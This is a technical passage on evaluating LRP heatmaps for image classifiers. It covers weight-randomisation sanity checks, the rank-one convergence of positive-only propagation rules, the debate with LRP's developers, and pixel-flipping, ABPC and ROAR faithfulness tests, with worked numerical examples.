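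CRP still relies on human judgement to name each channel from a set of example pictures. It also treats every channel as one concept, although a network may spread a concept over many channels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) looks for combinations of neurons instead. In a VGG-16 network, one combination picked out a watermark of Chinese characters that had become a shortcut for the label "carton", and removing its excess evidence reduced the network's reliance on the watermark. CRP's results also depend on the choice of propagation rule. In most of the tests by Dreyer and colleagues, switching off the channels ranked highest by the epsilon rule changed the output more than switching off those ranked highest by the z-plus rule, yet they used the z-plus rule for the context scores.

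### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

The copyright tag in the horse photographs was an unusually convenient shortcut to study. Unlike many shortcuts, it was small and lay away from the animal, and anyone could remove it or paste it onto a car with photo-editing software.

The colour cast in Camelyon17 covers the whole image, including the diseased cells. A network that relied on the colour could produce a heatmap with bright cells, and a pathologist would have no reason to object. Delzer and Bender argue that pixel heatmaps are hard to interpret when features overlap, especially features spread over the image, such as a colour cast or a background texture. Size is even harder to identify in a heatmap because it has no pixels of its own. Whether a network judges a follicle by its cell layers or by its diameter, the relevance is likely to fall on the follicle. An inspector who sees nothing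 odd in such a heatmap will not think of an image edit to try.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a model's reliance on an artefact to a user who did not know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution (the family to which LRP belongs), concept-based methods, and methods that identify influential training images. All were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, particularly when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The feature attributions also suggested that a model depended on an artefact when it did not.

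The aeroplane borders show that researchers can sometimes find an unknown shortcut, at least when it occupies a fixed part of the picture and they have a whole dataset of heatmaps to sort. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It judges a method by whether its explanations differ between models trained with a shortcut and models trained without one. This is a fair way to compare methods in the laboratory, but a hospital that has bought a single classifier has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

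## Networks with randomised upper layers

Anyone who can change a classifier's weights can test its heatmaps, even without a shortcut-free version for comparison. Replacing the weights near the output with random numbers in a copy of the network erases part of its training, and the copy can no longer classify anything. If the heatmaps look the same before and after, they cannot depend much on those weights, even though the weights help determine the predicted label. Several widely used LRP rules produce heatmaps that look the same, and for the alpha-1-beta-0 rule the cause is a mathematical property of the rule itself.

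### The test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another term for a heatmap). In its main form, it works from the output downwards:

1. Compute the trained network's heatmap for a picture.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
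4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Another is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels.

The upper layers combine features from the lower layers into a score for each label, so a heatmap that explains the score has to depend on them. Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a heatmap can change when the weights are randomised and still be wrong both before and after. Adebayo and colleagues also cite work on the converse problem, in which someone alters a heatmap while barely changing the predictions.

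A second version of the test uses a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing general about what the pictures show. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps reveal little about the relation between pictures and labels.

Plain gradients passed both versions of the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, failed. The team tested no LRP rule by name, but they tested gradient × input, which gives the same map as LRP-0 in plain ReLU networks. Its results depended on how they compared the maps. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. But when they kept the signs of the relevance values, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero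 almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The outline survives in the heatmap after the upper layers are randomised because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the heatmap always shows part of the image. In a handwritten digit on a black background, for instance, the background pixels are zero and can never receive relevance, whatever the network has learned, so the digit stands out in every map.

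### LRP on three networks

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied the test to LRP and related methods in *When Explanations Lie*. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard networks trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. All results come from 200 validation images. Randomising the last layer sometimes made the score negative, which flips the sign of an alpha-1-beta-0 map, so they also compared each map with its negative and kept the higher similarity.

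For one group of methods, which included the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the team had randomised convolutional layers as well as the fully connected ones. The other methods' maps changed clearly.

The same division appeared when they left the trained network intact and compared each picture's map for the correct label with its map for a random label. SSIM was again very close to 1 for the first group and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one example, they computed VGG-16's alpha-1-beta-0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled both to run from 0 to 1. The difference between the maps had an L1 norm, a measure based on absolute differences, of only 0.000371. A person looking at the two maps could not tell which was for which animal.

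They also removed labels from the experiment altogether. In place of real relevance, they fed two vectors of random numbers into an upper layer and propagated both towards the pixels. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point in the same direction:

s(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and close to 0 for two random vectors with many entries. Five random vectors for each of the 200 images gave 1,000 paths through each network. For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the vectors ended with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so the pattern at the bottom barely depended on the relevance that entered at the top. In the small network, the median for the alpha-1-beta-0 rule was above 0.999999.

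| Rule | Convergence on VGG-16 | Convergence on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | Yes, among the fastest | Yes, among the fastest |
| Alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Alpha-beta with α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker | Considerable |
| LRP-0 | No | No |
| Composite | Only in the convolutional layers | Yes |

Raising α and β far enough does prevent convergence, but the maps then become noisy. LRP-0 has the same drawback.

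### Why the maps converge

For one layer, the shares that the alpha-1-beta-0 rule assigns form a table of numbers, or matrix, Z. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i below. No entry is negative, because the rule counts only positive contributions, and each column adds up to 1 because of conservation. The whole backward pass is then a product of such matrices:

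heatmap = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

Here Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels, and v is a list with the score at the chosen label and zeros elsewhere. Changing the label changes only v, and randomising the upper layers changes only the matrices at the right-hand end.

A layer with two neurons below and two above is enough to show what happens. Suppose each upper neuron passes 60% of its relevance to one lower neuron and 40% to the other:

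Z = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

The relevance for one label starts entirely on the first neuron and the relevance for another starts entirely on the second, so the two starting vectors don't overlap.

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
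| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

After three layers, the two labels have almost the same map. Each step takes weighted averages of the previous values, and averaging can only bring the vectors closer together.

The result need not be flat. Adding a final layer with the matrix [[0.9, 0.7], [0.1, 0.3]], in which the first pixel supplies most of the input to both neurons, changes the maps to (0.801, 0.199) and (0.799, 0.201). Both have one bright pixel and one dark one, and either map alone would look like a definite explanation. But the pattern comes from the last matrix, which describes how this picture activated the lowest layer.

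Sixt and colleagues prove the general statement. Under certain conditions, a product of ever more non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = c·γᵀ for two vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting vector gives

C · v = (γᵀv) · c

The term γᵀv is a single number, so the choice of label can change the strength and sign of the map but not its pattern c. The software rescales each map when it draws the heatmap, which also removes the difference in strength. A real network has a finite number of layers, so it only approaches this limit.

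The conditions require the layers to mix relevance. If each upper neuron passed all its relevance to its own separate lower neuron, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would never converge. A fully connected layer mixes relevance thoroughly. A convolutional layer mixes the channels at each position, but it mixes different positions only as far as its small windows overlap, so convergence across the whole picture takes more layers.

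This explains why randomising the weights made broad areas of composite maps brighter or dimmer but left the fine detail unchanged. In VGG-16, a composite uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, where nothing converges, and those layers can send more relevance to one part of the picture than to another. Convergence begins only in the convolutional layers below, which use the alpha-beta rule. The composite maps that Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed for the dog and the cat fit this account because they differed in which animal was bright. The fur texture in such a map is weaker evidence than the location of the bright area.

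The composite of rules that helps on VGG-16 did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step below it treats all positions alike. The composite therefore does little to make relevance differ between areas, and several overlapping convolutions then mix any differences there are.

LRP-0 avoids this convergence because its matrices contain negative entries. The matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] also has columns that add up to 1, but three applications turn (1, 0) into (4.5, −3.5) and (0, 1) into (−3.5, 4.5), which point in nearly opposite directions. The entries have grown while each vector's sum is still 1, which may help explain why maps with large cancelling values look noisy.

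A rule can converge even with negative entries, as the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 does. The evidence for this is purely experimental, because the theorem does not cover that rule. The most direct test of the explanation used DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference picture. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it did not converge. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, so that positive and negative relevance propagated separately, it converged as they had predicted.

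### Subtracting one heatmap from another

Two years earlier, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had noticed the same insensitivity to labels. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, they computed maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" from pictures containing both animals. LRP with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in all but the first layer highlighted both animals for either label. A group of ten labels picked at random from the network's top hundred also gave almost the same map.

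Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second map that stands for "everything except a zebra":

R_contrastive = max(0, R_label − R_other)

The second map came from either spreading the score over all the other labels or reversing the signs of the last layer's weights for the chosen label. Subtracting one map from the other cancels whatever they have in common. On the mixed pictures, the result highlighted only the zebras for "zebra" and only the elephants for "African elephant".

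They also covered the 9 × 9 patch around the brightest point of each map and measured how much the label's score fell, averaged over the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other labels | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
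| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP improved on LRP in both networks, though only slightly on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation scored highest on VGG-16, even though its maps hardly depend on the upper layers. Evidently, a method can find a patch that matters without using the weights that distinguish one label from another.

Gu and colleagues attributed the insensitivity to the ReLUs, because a given picture activates the same neurons whichever label is being explained, and relevance can flow only through active neurons. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. There is good reason to reject it, because LRP-0 sends relevance through the same active neurons, yet its maps differ by label.

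They also object that the subtraction does not remove the convergence. In the two-pixel example, the maps (0.801, 0.199) and (0.799, 0.201) differ by about 0.002 per pixel, and contrastive LRP would draw that difference at full brightness. The zebra pictures show that the difference can contain real information about the label, but rescaling hides how small it is.

### The reply from LRP's developers

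Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In the first, they took the 30 regions that each heatmap ranked highest and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the picture. The faster the network's confidence in the label falls, the better the heatmap marks what the output depends on. They ran this test on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a blank picture. The randomisation test largely reversed this order.

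They argue that the fault lies with the randomisation test, beginning with how it measures similarity. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the formula for SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The constants C₁ and C₂ are small. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, the second factor is 2.01/2.01 = 1 for two maps that vary together perfectly (covariance 1) and 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005, for two unrelated maps (covariance 0). A method that ignored the network and output random noise would therefore get an almost perfect result in the test. The team shows that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

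This objection makes a low similarity hard to interpret, but it doesn't apply to a high one, because noise cannot raise SSIM to 1.

Their next argument concerns the layers that the test leaves intact. Write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomised upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. A faithful map must therefore leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five different sets of random numbers. The outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick remained visible in the LRP maps, while the surface of a lake and the grass remained dark. A map that explained only the activity at the twelfth layer, without using a label, already had much the same pattern.

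They add a probabilistic argument about the regions that stay bright. It compares two equally large groups of neurons, where every neuron in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. If the weights above them are random and the strongly active group contributes positively to a neuron, the weakly active group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. That chance rises to only about 9% if the weakly active group is nine times as large. The proof covers a single neuron, and they rely on experiments to extend it to whole networks. Strongly active regions are therefore likely to keep dominating the output even after its value has become meaningless.

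Finally, some networks change less than the test assumes. ResNets have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the result. The output then consists roughly of a part that depends on the randomised weights and a part that doesn't:

f(x) ≈ A(x; random weights) + B(x)

Randomising a single convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34 left the scores for all 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original scores. LRP made it possible to map the part of the signal that went through the skip connection separately from the smaller part that went through the random weights, and only the smaller part changed much. It was therefore correct for the full heatmap to stay similar. But skip connections can't explain why the maps also converged in VGG-16, which has none.

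Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change both the predictions and the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) had reached a similar position in a different way. It reports that results depend on the task. On specially built images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, even guided backpropagation passed, producing visibly different maps for trained and random networks. This paper also keeps the basic requirement that an explanation must depend on the model.

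### What the objections leave standing

The reply is a valid objection to using the test to rank methods. If one method's similarity falls to 0.4 and another's to 0.7, the first may simply be noisier, so the difference is not a reason to prefer gradients to an LRP composite.

It does not refute the rank-one argument, which is about the propagation rule and does not depend on randomisation experiments. The cat and spaniel maps came from a fully trained VGG-16 with only the label changed. Lower layers that do not respond to a carpet explain why the carpet is dark in both maps, but not why the relevance within the bright areas should be distributed identically for two different labels. LRP-0 maps have the same dark areas, yet they differ by label.

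As Arras and colleagues pointed out, some resemblance between the maps for different labels accurately reflects the network. But the network combines its features differently for each label, and a map that hardly changes with the label cannot show those differences.

The occlusion results are compatible with this. Sixt and colleagues note that images in the usual datasets contain only one class of object. A map of everything that strongly activated the network will fall mostly on that object, and blurring the object lowers the score for its label. A map can therefore do well on occlusion tests without containing anything specific to the label, as guided backpropagation does. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule also scores well on rendered scenes with several objects and a known correct region, so convergence does not make it useless for every network and task.

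A bright patch on a possible shortcut, such as a copyright tag, in a deep network's alpha-1-beta-0 map shows that the tag activated the network's lower layers. It is much weaker evidence that the score for "horse" depends on the tag, because the map for "sofa" might have the same patch. Computing the map for a second label takes seconds and shows whether it does. In the study of the horse photographs, the deep network's maps used α = 2 and β = 1, a setting that converged on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The edited photographs therefore provide better evidence than those maps for the claim that the network did not need the tag.

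### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers agree that many of the maps are insensitive but disagree on the cause. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that rules like alpha-1-beta-0 reconstruct the parts of the picture that activated the network. For a picture of a bird, the maps from a VGG-16 with random weights nearly reproduced the whole picture. The maps from the trained network kept the bird's edges but lost background details such as leaves and branches. The maps therefore reflect something the network has learned, even if it is not specific to a label.

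They also tried deleting weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected part and only the first row and column of each window in the convolutional layers. Unlike randomisation, this changed the maps markedly. They take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they read as predicting that no change to the upper layers should matter. That conclusion seems too strong, because the theorem requires layers that mix relevance, and a layer with nearly all its connections removed may no longer do so. The experiment does show that the maps' insensitivity to changes in the upper layers has limits.

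Zheng and colleagues also tested the argument about strongly active neurons. They started the backward pass from either the most active 10% of a layer's neurons or the least active 10% of those that were active at all. When they started from the upper layers, both choices produced the same map. They conclude that large activations are not the decisive factor. The result is also expected under rank-one convergence, because the starting vector should not matter after enough layers.

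In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) propose another cause of LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation. They too write LRP as a product of matrices, and they derive limits on how large the relevance values can become. The limit for gradients grows with the size of the network's weights, but the limit for the alpha-beta rule does not depend on the weights, and they attribute the low sensitivity to this difference. The explanation is at best partial, because two maps can stay within the same limit and still highlight different pixels.

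The insensitivity also appears in a newer variant. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a network into separate streams and then applies the epsilon rule. The rank correlation between maps from before and after randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 was about 1.00. The paper attributes this to slopes that shrink on the way down, so that changes near the output hardly affect the pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the field, lists modified backward rules among the choices that commonly cause failure in this test.

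*Playing the Network Backward*, a paper partly from the institute where much of LRP was developed, reports the most detailed re-test. It randomised whole networks, including the lower layers, so any remaining similarity could not come from learned features. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule's maps had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the correlation for an alpha-beta rule was 0.45, the highest of all the methods tested. Both values are far from 1, but even the epsilon rule, which is close to LRP-0, preserves some structure after all training is removed.

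The same paper treats the backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and compares the paths of trained and randomised networks. These differed about as much as the paths of two unrelated random networks, even where the heatmaps looked alike. The paths contain information about the trained weights, but a heatmap shows only their sum at each pixel, which loses much of that information. The paper concludes that "the map-level failure stands".

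## Removing the highlighted pixels

Region perturbation, or pixel flipping, directly tests whether the bright pixels in a heatmap influence the network's score, which randomising the network's weights cannot show. Researchers remove the brightest regions from a picture one after another and record how far the score falls. Binder and colleagues used this kind of test and found that several LRP variants performed better than plain gradients.

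### The procedure

The test needs a trained network, a picture and a heatmap of that picture.

1. Divide the picture into regions, such as squares of 9 × 9 pixels.
2. Rank the regions from most to least relevant according to the heatmap.
3. Replace the pixels of the top region with something uninformative, for example random colours, a constant grey or a blurred copy.
4. Run the altered picture through the network and record the score for the original label.
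5. Replace the next region as well, and continue for L steps.
6. Average the fall in the score over all steps and over many pictures.

Write x⁽⁰⁾ for the original picture and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the picture after k replacements. The result is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

The angle brackets stand for the average over pictures. Suppose a picture has a score of 10, and three of its regions contribute 5, 3 and 1. Removing them in that order gives scores of 10, 5, 2 and 1, so the AOPC is (0 + 5 + 8 + 9)/4 = 5.5. Removing them in the opposite order gives scores of 10, 9, 6 and 1, so the AOPC is 3.5.

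The number means little on its own, because it also depends on how badly the replacement disturbs the network. If replacing any region at all brought the score down to 1, every heatmap would get (0 + 9 + 9 + 9)/4 = 6.75, including a random one. A common variant therefore removes the regions in both orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), and takes the area between the two curves:

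ABPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ ( f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ in LeRF order) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ in MoRF order) ) ⟩

In the example, the difference is 5.5 − 3.5 = 2. It is 0 when every replacement is equally destructive, about 0 on average for a random ranking, and −2 for a reversed ranking.

### LRP against two older methods

Bach and colleagues tested LRP by flipping single black or white pixels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to regions of colour photographs. It compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, which sends a signal back through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way. The baseline was a random order of regions.

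The experiment used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. ILSVRC2012 is part of ImageNet and mostly shows objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places show scenes. In each picture, 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels were replaced with random colours, which altered 15.7% of the image. This was repeated ten times to even out the randomness.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order. The network used for that dataset had been trained on MIT Places images, and the team suggested that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike those in its training data.

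They also compared the sizes of the heatmap files, on the view that a good heatmap marks the relevant regions and little else, and so compresses well:

| Collection | Network trained on | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | MIT Places | 25 kB | 20 kB | 14 kB |
| ILSVRC2012 | ImageNet | 22 kB | 18 kB | 13 kB |
| MIT Places | MIT Places | 25 kB | 20 kB | 14 kB |

A heatmap's file size is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a smooth blob in the wrong place also compresses well. The AOPC result is stronger, partly because the team took LRP's settings from the earlier paper and did not tune them. But LRP beat only two other methods, and with only one way of replacing the removed pixels.

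### Why the score falls

The score can fall because the network has lost information it was using, or because it has never seen a picture with squares of noise in it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was evidently still present, but the first network could not use it in that form. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same criticism after adding random noise as a control to a comparison of heatmap methods.

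The replacement value matters too. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of a picture. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than painting all segments the same colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew with the number of segments, because small segments are often nearly uniform and filling them with their average colour changes little.

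Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) examined such choices more systematically in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They removed random regions and measured how much of the network's confidence in the original label remained. This value typically varied by 0.188 between types of replacement, 0.074 between numbers of regions, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between region shapes. Even two ResNet-50s differed, as one still recognised heavily covered pictures, apparently because it had learned during training to ignore blank patches.

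These choices can change which explanation method wins. Blücher and colleagues give an example with LRP, integrated gradients and gradient-based saliency:

| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from random training pictures | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Patches from random training pictures | Least relevant | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
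| Patches painted by a diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Patches painted by a diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Someone could choose a row to support either conclusion about whether LRP is the best of the three. ABPC, which combines both removal orders, gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of settings. This is a good reason to prefer the combined score, although consistent rankings could still share an error.

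No choice of replacement value solves the problem of interacting pixels. Suppose a network recognises a face if at least one eye is visible. Covering one eye doesn't change the score, but then covering the other removes the whole score, so each eye's importance depends on which was covered first. Likewise, in the two-pixel network, deleting x₁ lowers the output by 1 if x₂ is present but has no effect if x₂ is already gone. A heatmap gives each pixel a single value, and the test removes pixels in a single order, so neither can represent this dependence.

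### Seven methods on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much the protocol matters on medical images. None of the seven methods it evaluates is a form of LRP. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the attention weights of a vision transformer, and the other five (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM) use gradients. The study is therefore evidence about the test but not about how LRP would rank.

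The transformer sorted breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the transformer's confidence. A smaller area means confidence fell faster, which indicates a better heatmap. To remove a patch, they replaced it with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in the scan. In a fourth version, attention masking, they made the transformer skip the patch.

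| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map was hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, every method clearly beat chance. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking changes, but their two best methods differ by at most 0.010 in any column, well within the margins of error. There is stronger evidence that a bad choice of replacement can hide nearly all the differences between good maps and random ones. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which can't be used with a convolutional network such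 as VGG-16.

They also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three labels to make the comparison with the attention-only methods fairer. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's value rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the value for the random order. Its advantage seems to have come largely from information about the particular label, though the averaged version also handled negative gradients differently. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the numbers may not hold for better models.

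### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures. They rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under study, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train new networks on the altered pictures. If accuracy falls further than it does when pixels are removed at random, the method has found informative pixels.

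The ROAR experiments used three collections of photographs, with five networks trained for each of 18 methods at each level of removal. Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average many noisy maps, did much better. LRP was not tested. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that perturbation tests can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and ROAR is an obvious example.

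The main objection is that the heatmap explains the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. They also warned that accuracy may not fall if other pixels contain the same information.

Their own demonstration shows how far the two networks can differ. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only the first four carried information about the label:

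x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, and the label is positive if z > 0

Here only the first four entries of a are nonzero, η is noise that all the inputs share, and ε is separate noise for each input. They deliberately ranked the uninformative inputs first. As they removed inputs in this order, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they reached the informative inputs, after 75% of the removals. They concluded that, without retraining, the test had wrongly scored a worthless ranking as good.

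But the original model did use the twelve uninformative inputs. The weights of a least-squares model for these data are proportional to

a − d · (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

For an uninformative input, the first term is zero and the second is generally nonzero. These inputs are suppressors for the shared noise η, and the test without retraining correctly shows that the original model depends on them. ROAR measures whether inputs are needed to predict the label, which is closer to correctness about the world than to faithfulness to the model.

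A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. If a heatmap marked exactly the outline of each horse, removing the marked pixels would leave a horse-shaped hole, and the new network could learn to identify horses by that shape.

### Shortcuts pass the test

Like any faithfulness test, region perturbation cannot distinguish a shortcut from real evidence. The test doesn't use the true label, and Samek and colleagues ran it on whatever label the network had predicted. If the Fisher vector classifier were given a horse picture with a copyright tag, a heatmap that ranked the tag first would produce a steep curve. That heatmap might even score better than one from a network that recognises horses properly, because a tag covers fewer squares than a horse.

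ROAR can err in the opposite direction. If researchers removed the tag from every training picture, a retrained classifier could learn to use the hurdles and the horses, and its accuracy might hardly change. The original classifier's heatmap would then get a low score even though it correctly showed that the classifier relied on the tag.

A map can also pass this test when it explains a different task. In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 20 VGG-16 networks on portraits of 101 people, half to identify the person and half to classify the person's gender. They covered the most relevant pixels according to composite LRP maps, and accuracy fell towards chance as they covered more. They then chose the pixels using the map of a network with the same pre-training but fine-tuned for the other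 task. The drop in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the drop with the network's own map.

Fine-tuning had changed only the last layer, so networks with the same pre-training shared most of their features, and some agreement between their maps was expected. Still, the test did not distinguish maps for identifying a person from maps for classifying the person as a man or a woman. Pre-training made more difference than the task. In three of the four combinations of pre-training and task, removing the pixels highlighted by a network with different pre-training reduced performance less.

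### Propagation rules on Imagenette

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri compared propagation rules by ABPC in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. They used 200 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They tested VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden neurons can have negative values.

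Negative values cause trouble for the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. When all the contributions to a neuron are negative, the rule has nothing to distribute its relevance to, and in ConvNeXt-Tiny it lost 45% of the score in the median picture. Gibaru and Nyiri repaired it by dividing the relevance among the negative contributions in such cases. They also proposed a new rule whose weights depend on the neuron's activity:

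Rᵢ = Σⱼ (αⱼ · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + (1 − αⱼ) · |zᵢⱼ⁻| / |zⱼ⁻|) · Rⱼ

Here αⱼ is the neuron's value divided by the largest value in its layer, so a very active neuron sends most of its relevance to the inputs that excited it. They call these weights Hebbian, after a theory of how connections between neurons grow stronger.

| Rule | ABPC on VGG-16 | ABPC on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.216 |
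| Gradient × input | 0.053 (same map as LRP-0) | 0.063 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0, repaired for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.431 | 0.216 |
| Alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | |
| Hebbian weights | 0.419 | 0.249 |
| Random order | −0.001 | |

The Hebbian rule had the highest score of the rules tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not on VGG-16. Its lead on ConvNeXt-Tiny held in a second test, in which Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the 10% most relevant pixels and blurred the rest. The network still labelled 47% of the photographs correctly with the Hebbian rule, compared with 41% with the repaired alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

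The ranking may not reflect faithfulness in general. On VGG-16, where αⱼ lies between 0 and 1, the Hebbian rule gives positive relevance to inputs that lowered a neuron's value, yet the test hardly penalised it. Bach and colleagues had used a way of dividing relevance with the same defect to show that conservation does not make a map meaningful.

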